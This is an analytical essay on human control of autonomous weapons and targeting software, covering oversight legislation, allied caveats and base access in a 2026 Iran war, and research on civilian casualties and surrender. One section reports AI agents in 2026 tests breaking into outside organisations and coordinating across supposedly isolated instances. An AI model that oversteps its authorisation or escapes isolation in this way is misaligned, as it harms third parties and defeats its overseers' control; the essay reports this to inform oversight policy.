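The draft also requires designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, a phrase Senator Mark Kelly had promoted, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The records and the incident database would probably be more useful than this phrase, because they would give investigators something to check. Patriot's close calls in 1991, for example, are known mostly from anecdotes.

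The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which came largely from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Both parties were therefore willing to support more constraint during the war with Iran. But the provisions were not yet law by mid-November, and the House and Senate still had to negotiate a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If that bill omits the provisions, a later one may well include them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

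### What officers trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies military technology, has tested officers' attitudes with survey experiments, in which people read versions of a scenario that differ in a few details. In 2023 he surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The scenarios differed in whether forces used AI for battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a person oversaw the AI.

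The officers trusted AI more when forces used it on the battlefield under human oversight than when it made strategic decisions by itself. Some supported adopting systems they did not trust, perhaps because they expected rivals to have them.

This is modest evidence that officers value human oversight themselves, and don't see it only as something lawyers impose on them. But students at two colleges may not represent the whole officer corps, and people may act differently in combat than on a questionnaire. Patriot crews trusted their system too much in 2003, and a survey beforehand might not have revealed that.

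### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026 some AI developers found that their agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had done things nobody had authorised. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

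These cases show that an agent with a broad goal and powerful tools can take steps its owners never considered. They don't show that a ship's gun will start choosing new kinds of target, because the gun's software can only track and fire at objects that meet its criteria. They also don't give an error rate for weapons, since the developers were testing hacking.

Such tests matter more for command networks. NDTV reports that in June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders better information faster, while keeping human judgement central to targeting. An agent in that network that exceeded its permissions could change or leak the information officers rely on, even if a person still approved every strike.

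### What to ask before accepting a system

A commander should have answers to these questions before using an autonomous system:

1. What may it attack, where and for how long, and what will it do if it loses its link?
2. How do the test conditions differ from those here, including civilians, decoys and jamming?
3. How many wrong targets did it choose in testing, and out of how many chances?
4. Did the testers use the same software version that is now installed?
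5. How many attacks could it make between the first sign of an error and a successful halt?
6. Who can order the halt, and do they need anyone's permission?
7. How will it avoid friendly units, and how will they know where it is?
8. How could an enemy trick it into attacking the wrong target?
9. What does it record, and who will check the records?

If nobody knows the answer to one of these questions, the commander may still be able to use the weapon where the answer matters less. For example, a drone that nobody has tested near civilians might be acceptable over open sea.

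Control is only nominal when a person has the title of supervisor but can't change what the system does. Signs of this are that nobody in the unit has ever practised halting the system, or that the operator watches so many systems that he learns of attacks only afterwards. It is also a bad sign if updates arrive without an explanation of what has changed, or if records show errors but no operator has ever intervened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

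A unit can also test directly whether its crew can predict the system. The crew looks at 50 simulated situations and writes down whether the weapon will fire in each, and then the unit runs the software. If the crew is right 45 times, the commander should examine the other five. If the weapon unexpectedly holds fire, he may lose a target or leave a position exposed. If it fires at something the crew expected it to ignore, he should not switch it on in that situation.

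## Estimating what allies will accept

An ally may refuse to support a system that a commander trusts, which matters when the system depends on the ally's airfields, radars or intelligence. For example, American software might pick targets for a coalition using data from several members. If the United States wants to drop the approval step, a member that objects can restrict its own forces, close its bases, stop sending data or reject the software after a legal review.

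Governments used some of these methods against the United States in 2025 and 2026 because they objected to the legality of particular strikes or of the Iran war as a whole. We know of no public case in which an ally withheld cooperation because of an AI system, so these disputes are only indirect evidence of how allies would react to one.

### Caveats and red cards

A national caveat is a limit that a government puts on what its own forces may do under a coalition's command. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. Its rules on opening fire were also stricter than the American ones until it loosened them in 2009. In an air campaign, a government can also place a "red card" officer in the operations centre who can stop its aircraft from attacking a target. Pilots sometimes apply such limits themselves. Australia's *Sun-Herald* reported in 2004 that Australian pilots had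 broken off about 40 bombing runs over Iraq in 2003 because what they saw did not match their intelligence.

A red-card holder can study ten proposed targets a day, but not a thousand. If software gives an aircraft its target seconds before the attack, the officer must either delay the aircraft or let the software apply his government's caveats. Software could apply some caveats well. It could refuse to assign a British aircraft any target that no person has approved, or any building within 200 m of a school on the map, but it can't apply a caveat that depends on facts nobody has recorded.

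### Bases and airspace

Caveats cover only the ally's own forces, so an ally that lends an airfield needs another way to control how it is used. In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, blocked the US from using Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for a first strike on Iran, according to British press reports summarised in *Britain blocking use of air bases Trump says would be needed* (Lendon 2026). On March 1, after Iran had attacked its neighbours, he allowed the US to use both bases to strike the missiles threatening those countries. On March 20 the government extended this permission to missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept a similar policy, according to The Jerusalem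 Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questions whether anyone could tell which Iranian sites had fired at which countries. Software that ranks launchers by threat would have the same difficulty. Analysts would have to record which countries each launcher had fired at, and Britain would need to see those records to check that the Americans were respecting its limit.

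Britain may have had no such access. The Ministry of Defence declined to tell reporters whether it approved the bombers' targets in advance or checked them afterwards, according to Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026). The group, which campaigns on armed drones, thinks a British officer probably could not have vetoed a mission, because the bombers took orders only from American commanders and may have received their targets after take-off.

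Spain refused more firmly, barring flights connected with the war from its bases at Rota and Morón and later from its airspace. Fifteen American tanker aircraft left for France and Germany, and the United States turned to Fairford as a base for its bombers, according to Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*. Bombers from Fairford then had to avoid Spain by flying over the Atlantic or through French airspace, according to AVweb's *Spain Bars U.S. Iran-Related Military Flights From Its Airspace*.

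The Americans used more time and fuel because of the refusal, but it did not stop the campaign. Spain still hosted routine American logistics, and its controllers in Seville helped B-2 bombers navigate through international airspace on their way to Iran. By August the United States was expanding Morón's capacity for bombers, according to *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026). A planner should therefore treat the loss of a base as a real setback without assuming that it ends an alliance.

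### Shared intelligence

In autumn 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sending the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. It had shared the information so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest their crews. When American forces began destroying the boats instead, Britain feared that they would use its intelligence to select targets, according to Avaz's *Velika Britanija obustavlja razmjenu obavještajnih podataka sa SAD*, which relays a CNN report based on unnamed sources. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

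The strikes continued regardless, and WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025) counted 21 of them by November 21, with 83 people killed. British personnel still served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to Ministry of Defence records reported in Overton's *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (2026).

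The Caribbean dispute would be harder to settle if software combined the data. A single track might come from an American radar, a British intercept and a Dutch satellite image. If Britain allows its intercepts to be used for warning but not targeting, the software has to keep that restriction attached to the data through every step. If it can't, Britain must either accept that its intercepts may be used for strikes or withhold the whole feed, including the part that warns coalition troops of attacks. Britain can stop sending new data within hours, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from the old data.

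### Weapons reviews and liability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain, France and Germany have joined, but the United States has not and reviews weapons under its own policy. If Germany bought an American system, it could not rely on an American review alone, because it has joined treaties that the United States has not and may plan to use the system in different conditions. For example, software that recognises launchers reliably in the desert may fail in an Estonian forest.

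This lets an ally veto its own acquisitions, but not software that only American forces use. Specialists also disagree about whether a targeting aid counts as a means or method of warfare, so one ally may review it while another does not.

An ally that only supplies data or an airfield still has to consider its legal liability for helping. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an act that would also be unlawful if the helper did it. *The Times* reported that Britain's refusal in February was based on this rule.

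A country that supplies one radar feed cannot foresee every strike that will result from it. But if test results showed that the software often mistook ambulances for army trucks, a government that kept sending data would struggle to claim it didn't know the risk. The rule therefore gives allies a reason to demand safeguards, but unfortunately it also gives them a reason not to ask for the test results.

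In a related case in July 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by Yemeni citizens whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. They had argued that Germany had to act because the United States relayed drone data through its base at Ramstein. But the court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case is sufficiently connected to Germany and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A single mistaken strike is unlikely to meet this test, but a software fault that the operator knew about and didn't fix might.

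### What NATO and its members have promised

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed its members to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO (2022) describes the review board that helps members apply them. Governability requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. None of the six principles requires a person to approve each shot, so a ship's gun in automatic engagement mode can comply, but they rule out a system that nobody can halt or whose choices nobody can reconstruct.

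NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims to speed up the adoption of AI and prioritises making members' AI systems work together (NATO, 2024). The alliance published only a summary at the time, with few details (Breaking Defense, *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT*, 2024). The principles are political commitments, and the board can't veto a member's weapon.

The three largest European military powers have gone somewhat further:

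- **Britain** has opposed, since 2022, AI-enabled weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It has not promised a person's approval for every attack.
- **France** rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set their limits and remain responsible.
- **Germany** rejects lethal weapons outside human control. In 2022 it joined France in proposing to outlaw those and regulate the rest.

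None of the three joined the seven states that pressed in Geneva for a binding treaty within a year. On this record, all three would probably accept automatic fire at incoming missiles and refuse to support a weapon that hunts people without limits set by a commander. Their policies leave them room to decide the cases in between, such as a drone that chooses among military vehicles in a set area, so an American planner would have to ask them about those cases.

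### What the landmine and cluster-munition treaties allowed

Many NATO members have banned weapons that the United States kept. The 1997 landmine treaty forbids countries that joined it to use anti-personnel mines or to assist anyone who does. It has no clause on joint operations, so several allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, declared that merely taking part in an operation with a country outside the treaty did not count as assistance. Norway, Italy and Spain had American mines removed from their territory, while Germany treated the American stocks there as outside its jurisdiction.

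The allies seldom faced a harder case, because American forces hardly used such mines after 1997. Allied objections may have been one reason. Another was that the United States was usually attacking or patrolling in the wars it fought, so it had little use for minefields.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar ban on assistance, but negotiators added Article 21 to protect alliances. Paragraph 3 lets members join operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Paragraph 4 forbids a member to use them itself, or to expressly request them when it alone controls the choice of munition. A British officer under fire may therefore ask for American air support without asking which bomb the aircraft carries.

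Members disagree about how much help Article 21 permits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues that the article allows participation but makes no exception to the ban on assistance. Some governments have read it more loosely, and a few cited it in 2021 when they opposed condemning all use of cluster munitions (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The question was still open in June 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain's trust in the article was too optimistic, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*.

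The Convention on Cluster Munitions seems to have caused the United States only modest practical difficulty. The United States moved its cluster munitions out of Britain and Norway, and put diplomatic effort into the treaty's wording. The Monitor's *Interoperability (Article 21)* (2011) counts 57 leaked American cables, from 24 locations, about US concerns over the negotiations. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023, some reportedly passed through Germany, a member of the convention, and cooperation continued. There is no public total of the time planners and lawyers spent keeping allied forces within the rules.

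A similar clause for autonomous weapons would let allied officers request support without asking for the autonomous option. But it would also have to settle whether an ally's data can be used for autonomous targeting, a question that seldom arose with bombs. An American aircraft can drop a cluster bomb without British data, whereas targeting software may depend on that data for every strike. An ally may therefore be able to demand more than the treaties indicate.

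### The threat from Russia and dependence on Washington

Five NATO members have dropped a constraint because Russia, a dangerous neighbour, never accepted it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty, most recently Poland on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia. Finland now plans to build a million mines, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). Lithuania also left the cluster-munition convention in March 2025.

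Ukraine can't leave the treaty as easily, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced that it had "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit suspension.

The withdrawals are the best evidence in this section for the premise about rivals. A mine also resembles a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever sets it off. The five countries lost little allied cooperation by leaving. Germany, for example, has stayed in the treaty but is still building up a brigade in Lithuania. The harm to civilians may be greater. Global Rift cites Landmine Monitor's count of at least 6,929 casualties from mines and leftover explosives in 2025, though earlier and current wars caused these, not the withdrawals.

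But the five governments feared an invasion across a land border, not responding to an attack seconds too late. They also acted openly, through their parliaments, and planned to use the mines on their own soil. They would probably accept more automatic air defence, but their decision is much weaker evidence about whether they would support a drone that selects people as targets in a foreign city.

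Dependence on the US also weakens an ally's objections. In March 2025, about six months after stating its requirement, NATO bought its own version of Maven, the targeting aid that US forces later used against Iran. An alliance that plans operations with American software can't easily reject updates to it. Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) reports that Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine the same month, during a diplomatic dispute. A government that fears similar treatment may keep its doubts to itself. However, the Maven purchase is evidence only that allies accept AI that proposes targets, not that they accept weapons that fire without approval.

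### When allies raise standards and when they lower them

Allies are most likely to raise standards when they can stay out of a war without serious harm to themselves and have something the leading power needs. Spain met the first condition in 2026 and partly met the second. Its objection would have hindered the Americans more if France, Germany and Britain had also refused, because the tankers and bombers would have had fewer places to go.

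A threat can quickly reverse an ally's position. Britain changed its mind about its bases within two weeks, after Iran began attacking countries that Britain wanted to protect. Britain still attached conditions, so the threat lowered its standard but didn't remove it. In a war over the Baltic states, the most exposed allies would probably ask for faster weapons, while allies further away might still insist on review of strikes that could kill civilians or provoke a nuclear response.

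Either kind of pressure depends on what allies can see. A government knows when a bomber takes off from its runway, but may never learn that a software update has removed an approval step. Secrecy might delay an objection, but it would make discovery more damaging, because the ally would have reason to doubt everything else it had heard about the software.

### A hypothetical ally with an airfield and radars

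In a hypothetical example, a leading power finds 200 targets a day with an approval step in place. It flies 120 sorties, each of which can hit two targets, so it could hit 240 and hits all 200. Without the approval step it would find 260. One ally hosts 30 of the sorties and supplies a quarter of the targets.

| | Targets found | Targets the sorties can hit | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the approval step | 200 | 240 | 200 |
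| Drop it, and the ally stays | 260 | 240 | 240 |
| Drop it, and the ally closes its base | 260 | 220 | 220 |
| Drop it, and the ally withdraws its base and data | 195 | 180 | 180 |

The third row assumes that the displaced aircraft fly 20 sorties a day from further away, much as the tankers that left Spain kept working. In that case, dropping the approval step still adds 20 hits a day. If the ally withdraws everything, the leading power makes 20 fewer hits a day than before.

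If the ally withdraws completely with probability q and otherwise stays, dropping the step changes the number of hits by an average of 40(1 − q) − 20q, or 40 − 60q. This is a gain as long as q is below 67%. If the ally supplied 40% of the targets instead of 25%, a complete withdrawal would leave 156 hits, and the threshold would fall to 48%.

This calculation counts every hit as a gain, although a reviewer would have rejected some of the new targets. If a quarter of the 40 additional strikes hit the wrong target, the gain falls to 30. Those ten mistakes a day would also raise q, since they are what the ally feared.

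The leading power can instead keep the approval step for targets that come from the ally's data and for every strike from the ally's base, and drop it elsewhere. Its own data then yields 195 targets, and the 90 sorties from its own bases can hit 180 of them. The ally's data yields 50 approved targets, and the aircraft at the ally's base can hit them all. The total of 230 hits preserves 30 of the 40 additional hits without asking the ally to support a strike that no person approved.

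The ally might still refuse. Drone Wars UK objects that Britain's "defensive" help in the Iran war freed other bases and equipment for offensive operations, and the ally's help would do the same here. The ally would be more likely to agree if the leading power let it inspect the approval records for strikes that used its base or data.

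## Estimating what lawful conduct gains and costs in war

Like allies who withdraw their help, civilians can weaken a campaign by no longer reporting roadside bombs, enemy soldiers by refusing to surrender, and voters by demanding that the troops come home. When officers call legitimacy a military resource, they mean the help that people give because they think a force is behaving acceptably.

Lawful conduct could benefit the side that practises it in four ways:

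- The enemy gains fewer recruits and makes fewer attacks, because fewer people want revenge.
- Civilians pass on more tips about the enemy.
- More enemy soldiers surrender, because they expect to survive captivity.
- Support at home and abroad holds up better.

A military has to obey the law of armed conflict even if none of these benefits appears. The benefits matter to a planner who is considering a limit stricter than the law, or who expects more mistaken strikes after an approval step is removed. Most of the research also measures civilian deaths, which don't establish whether an attack was lawful, because lawful attacks can kill civilians and unlawful ones can kill none.

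### Revenge in Afghanistan and Iraq

Luke Condra and three colleagues tested the revenge effect in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They used NATO records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties in Afghanistan and compared districts with similar past trends in violence. A typical incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Casualties in other districts had no such effect, which suggests that people were avenging neighbours and relatives rather than reacting to propaganda. The team found no similar reaction in Iraq.

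Condra and Jacob Shapiro, another member of the team, later found that civilian deaths affected insurgent attacks in Iraq after all. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro 2014) describes their study, which used detailed records of where violence occurred from 2004 to 2009. Attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. But the rise did not appear in religiously mixed areas, and the fall did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

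As a rough calculation, suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 20 of them would cause a typical incident, and reviewers stop half of those. Removing the review would add ten incidents. At the Afghan rate, about 60 more attacks would follow within six weeks. The team's first estimate for Iraq implies no detectable increase. A planner who counts only the time saved by removing the review is assuming that, as in that first Iraq estimate, the extra incidents would not detectably increase attacks in the next war.

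### Unequal blame

A force might hope that the enemy's cruelty will make its own mistakes seem minor. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, where the Taliban was strongest. Villagers could not safely say which side they supported, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. They asked the men what they thought of a policy such as prison reform, but told some of them that the Taliban or the NATO-led force, ISAF, had proposed it. The difference between the groups' answers measures support for the side named.

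Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but men harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF more. A foreign force therefore lost support through its own errors without gaining much from the enemy's. Small, targeted aid to people ISAF had harmed seemed to win back much of the lost support, though not all of it, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

The sample came from the Taliban's heartland, so the imbalance may be smaller where people see foreign troops as protectors. People would probably be more forgiving of their own army when it is defending them.

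### Tips from civilians

Civilians can often identify insurgents who are hidden from drones. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used newly declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq. The published version of their paper, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, covers 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. Tips fell after Coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

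Wright, Condra and colleagues likewise found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that Afghan civilians gave security forces more intelligence after being harmed by insurgents. This is consistent with the survey of Pashtun villages, because a farmer whose son died on a Taliban mine may report the next mine and still dislike the foreigners who clear it.

Tips are also an input to targeting software. A camera may show six men entering a house, but a neighbour knows they came for a wedding. If mistaken strikes lead to fewer tips, the software has less information to help avoid the next mistake.

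### Bombing in Vietnam

The best evidence on heavier force comes from the Vietnam War. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) examined who controlled each hamlet before and after American bombing. It measured control with the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System, which used a five-point scale, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011). American aircraft tended to bomb places where the communist Viet Cong was already strong, so a simple comparison would make bombing look responsible for Viet Cong control that preceded it. The researchers dealt with this partly by matching bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

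The economists Dell and Querubin reached a similar result by studying how software rounded hamlets' security scores. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score between 1 and 5, but planners saw only the rounded score. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost identical, but the first received a lower grade, which led to more bombing. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

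The two economists also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between military regions. Commanders on one side relied on overwhelming firepower, while those on the other put more effort into winning people over. Insurgents attacked more on the firepower side, and people there thought worse of the Americans. Other differences between the regions could explain some of this, so the rounding result is stronger evidence.

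### Shelling in Chechnya

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya, where Russia fought a separatist insurgency. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005. Soviet and Russian doctrine calls for "harassment and interdiction" fire at random times, even without signs of the enemy, and one base fired most of its shells this way. At another base, drunk soldiers or accidents caused much of the shelling. Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one similar in population, poverty, terrain, recent attacks and other factors.

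| Average insurgent attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.61 in the shelled villages and by 0.10 in the others. The difference, 0.51, is 24% of the original level. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents had not simply moved there.

Lyall suggests two reasons why such violence can work. Heavy shelling can drive away the people who feed and shelter insurgents. Lighter shelling can make villagers blame the insurgents for attracting it and press them to stop attacking. The effect also appeared when he looked at each base separately, including the one with the drunk gunners. Some of those shells were fired in error, which counts against the claim that errors always strengthen the enemy.

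A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubts that the harassing fire was random. If gunners spared villages where they expected trouble, the comparison would make the shelling look more effective than it was. Matching reduces this problem, but it can't adjust for information that only the Russians had.

The result also covers only 90 days and only attacks inside Chechnya. It leaves out the hostage-takings at a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004, in which more than 450 people died. Nobody knows how much the shelling contributed to those attacks, but Lyall's method would miss revenge of that kind. He warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars, and notes that Russia never tried a gentler approach, which might have worked better.

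Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 soldiers on the Russian side, with a range of 25 to 120. It killed at least 265 people in the villages, nearly four for each soldier saved. He calls such shelling morally abhorrent and a war crime.

### When targeting civilians has worked

Alexander Downes, who wrote *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), argues that indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency, but only if the population and territory are small and the rebels have no foreign refuge or supplies. His main example is the Boer War in South Africa. From 1900 British forces burned farms and moved Boer families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Many thousands of Black Africans died in separate camps. The Boer fighters lost their food and shelter, and surrendered in 1902.

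Restraint is therefore not always the more effective choice, and people who defend it only on practical grounds will sometimes lose the argument. But Downes's conditions do not hold in most of the wars for which large militaries are buying AI. Taiwan, for example, has 23 million people, and Ukraine has suppliers across several borders. The British also succeeded by emptying the countryside for two years, which is very different from carrying out a strike 30 seconds sooner.

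### Did the 2009 directive cost soldiers' lives?

Restraint can also lead to the deaths of a military's own troops. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered officers to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. This tactical directive was stricter than the law of armed conflict, although it allowed troops to defend themselves when they had no other option. Shapiro notes that commanders had struggled for years over how much risk to their troops they should accept to protect civilians.

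Many soldiers said the directive left them exposed. They most often cite the battle of Ganjgal on September 8, 2009, where insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops. Five Americans died, one weeks later from his wounds. Survivors blamed the new rules, saying officers had refused their repeated requests for artillery. A joint Army and Marine investigation criticised the officers in the operations centre for negligent leadership. Both accounts may be right, because a poor officer can easily use a cautious rule to justify refusing support.

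The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. American military deaths rose over the same period, from 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. But the number of American troops roughly tripled, so the death rate changed little. Larry Lewis, who reviewed civilian casualties for the US military, found no sign that reducing them had increased the forces' own casualties.

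These figures can't show whether limits on air support led to more troop deaths. The extra troops went to the most dangerous provinces, which should have raised the death rate, while better vehicles and medical care should have lowered it. The national rate could also have stayed steady while losses rose in units that often needed air support. To test this properly, researchers would have to compare firefights in which commanders granted air support with similar ones in which they refused it.

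General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. He had concluded that some officers were applying the directive more strictly than it required. Someone who wants to remove a constraint because it endangers troops should first check whether it is being applied too strictly, since correcting that may save the same lives.

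### Enemy soldiers who give up

Every enemy soldier who surrenders is one fewer to fight. In *Democracies at War*, Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect better treatment. In 1945, for example, many German units travelled west to surrender to the Americans and British instead of the Soviets.

The evidence is indirect because it uses a country's type of government to stand in for how it treats prisoners. Desch disputes the broader claim that democracies are more likely to win wars. If he is right, soldiers may still prefer a captor who feeds them, but that preference would affect the war's outcome less than Reiter and Stam suggest.

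Surrender also spreads from one battle to another. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) studied 597 battles in 82 conflicts between 1939 and 2011. They found that soldiers surrendered more when they had learned of high rates of surrender in earlier battles, according to AcaWiki's *Until the Bitter End?*. If a reputation for decent treatment persuades one unit to surrender, others may follow. News that a force kills soldiers who try to surrender might stop the spread just as quickly.

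A weapon that chooses its own targets could therefore discourage surrender, an effect that hit rates don't measure. Ukraine runs a hotline called "I Want to Live" for Russian soldiers who wish to surrender, and has published instructions for surrendering to a drone. A pilot watches the soldier through the drone's camera and leads him to Ukrainian lines. A drone without a link to a pilot can do this only if its software can recognise surrender and respond appropriately. Even if it recognises most attempts, soldiers who have seen one failure on video may decide that fighting is safer.

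### Reciprocity between states

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), by James Morrow of the University of Michigan, explains compliance mainly by reciprocity. Each side obeys a rule because it expects the other side to do the same, and to retaliate against violations. This effect is stronger when both sides have ratified the treaty. Democracies are more likely to obey a treaty they have ratified, but ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave.

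Morrow's later book covers nine areas of law in wars between states from 1899 to 1991. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow found that ratification by both sides made restraint more likely, but also made retaliation more likely once restraint failed. About 4% of Western prisoners in German camps died during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the prisoner treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. The difference in death rates probably overstates the effect of reciprocity, because the Nazis also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned for millions of them to starve.

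Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, found that states mostly kept the rules on chemical weapons and mostly broke the limits on attacking civilians, with a mixed record on prisoners. Compliance is lowest where individual soldiers have the most opportunity to break the rules, because a government can secure its chemical weapons but can't monitor every soldier.

This gives supporters of automation one of their better arguments. Software does not take revenge for a dead friend, and a government can control it centrally, as it does chemical weapons. A weapon built with the right limits may stay within them more reliably than a frightened soldier would.

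Central control also makes mistakes look deliberate. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, his government can put him on trial and tell the enemy that he broke orders. But if 50 drones attack men who are surrendering, the enemy may reasonably infer that someone programmed them to. Morrow's evidence suggests that the enemy could then retaliate against the prisoners it holds. Such retaliation would be unlawful, since a state must treat prisoners humanely whatever its enemy does.

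### Support at home

Civilian deaths abroad lower support for a war, at least in surveys. Robert Johns and Graeme Davies (2019) ran four experiments in the United States and Britain that varied the number of foreign civilians killed in a described operation. Higher death tolls always reduced support, by a moderate amount.

Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, in *Losing on the Home Front*, used surveys from eight NATO countries that sent troops to Afghanistan and found that battlefield deaths among a country's own troops increased public demand for withdrawal. The effect was much weaker when a major sporting event pushed the deaths out of the news. A limit that protects civilians but puts troops at greater risk can therefore lose public support as well as gain it. No study measures the two effects on one scale, so nobody knows how many civilian deaths affect voters as much as one soldier's death.

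### From insurgencies to wars between states

Most of the evidence on revenge and tips comes from counterinsurgency, in which an army fights rebels who live among civilians. Much of it would apply poorly to a naval war in the Pacific, because a state can conscript soldiers whether or not they want revenge, and satellites can find a destroyer without tips from civilians.

Tips can still matter when states fight on land. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukrainians used a government chatbot to report the positions of Russian troops. But they were helping their own army against an invader, and would probably have done so even if Russia had killed fewer civilians. The counterinsurgency findings become more relevant once an army occupies enemy territory. In Iraq, the Americans faced an insurgency within months of defeating the country's regular forces.

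The evidence on surrender and reciprocity applies better to wars between states, because most of it comes from such wars. But Chilton has two doubts about applying Morrow's results to future wars. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification is no longer strong evidence of a government's intentions. Wars between states have also become rarer, so there are fewer recent cases to learn from.

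There is little evidence that hurting a population makes an enemy state give in. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter (2001) studied attempts to coerce states with air power from 1917 to 1999. They found that air power worked better when it threatened the target's military, but that the vulnerability of the civilian population made no difference to success.

For a war between large states, a planner should give most weight to surrender, retaliation against prisoners and public support, and little to recruitment by the enemy. The case for restraint is weaker in a short war at sea than in a long war on land.

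### When software repeats an error

The Vietnam studies also show a risk of targeting by formula. If bombing made a hamlet less secure, its next score would fall, which could lead to more bombing. Planners who looked only at the scores would conclude that the hamlet needed more bombing, without seeing that earlier bombing had made it insecure.

Modern software can repeat a mistake much faster. Suppose a targeting aid classifies every former barracks as a military site, including those that are now schools or clinics, and this leads to two wrong strikes a day. If investigators need three weeks to find the cause, the force will have made 42 wrong strikes by then. The Afghan estimate of six further attacks per incident came from scattered errors and may not hold for a series like this, because people who see clinic after clinic destroyed may stop believing that any of the strikes are accidental.

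Knowing about a fault also changes a commander's legal position. If he could not have known that his software confuses clinics with barracks, a strike on a clinic may have been an honest mistake. Once he knows, the duty of precaution requires him to correct the software or check those targets another way. If he does neither, later strikes on clinics are much harder to excuse.

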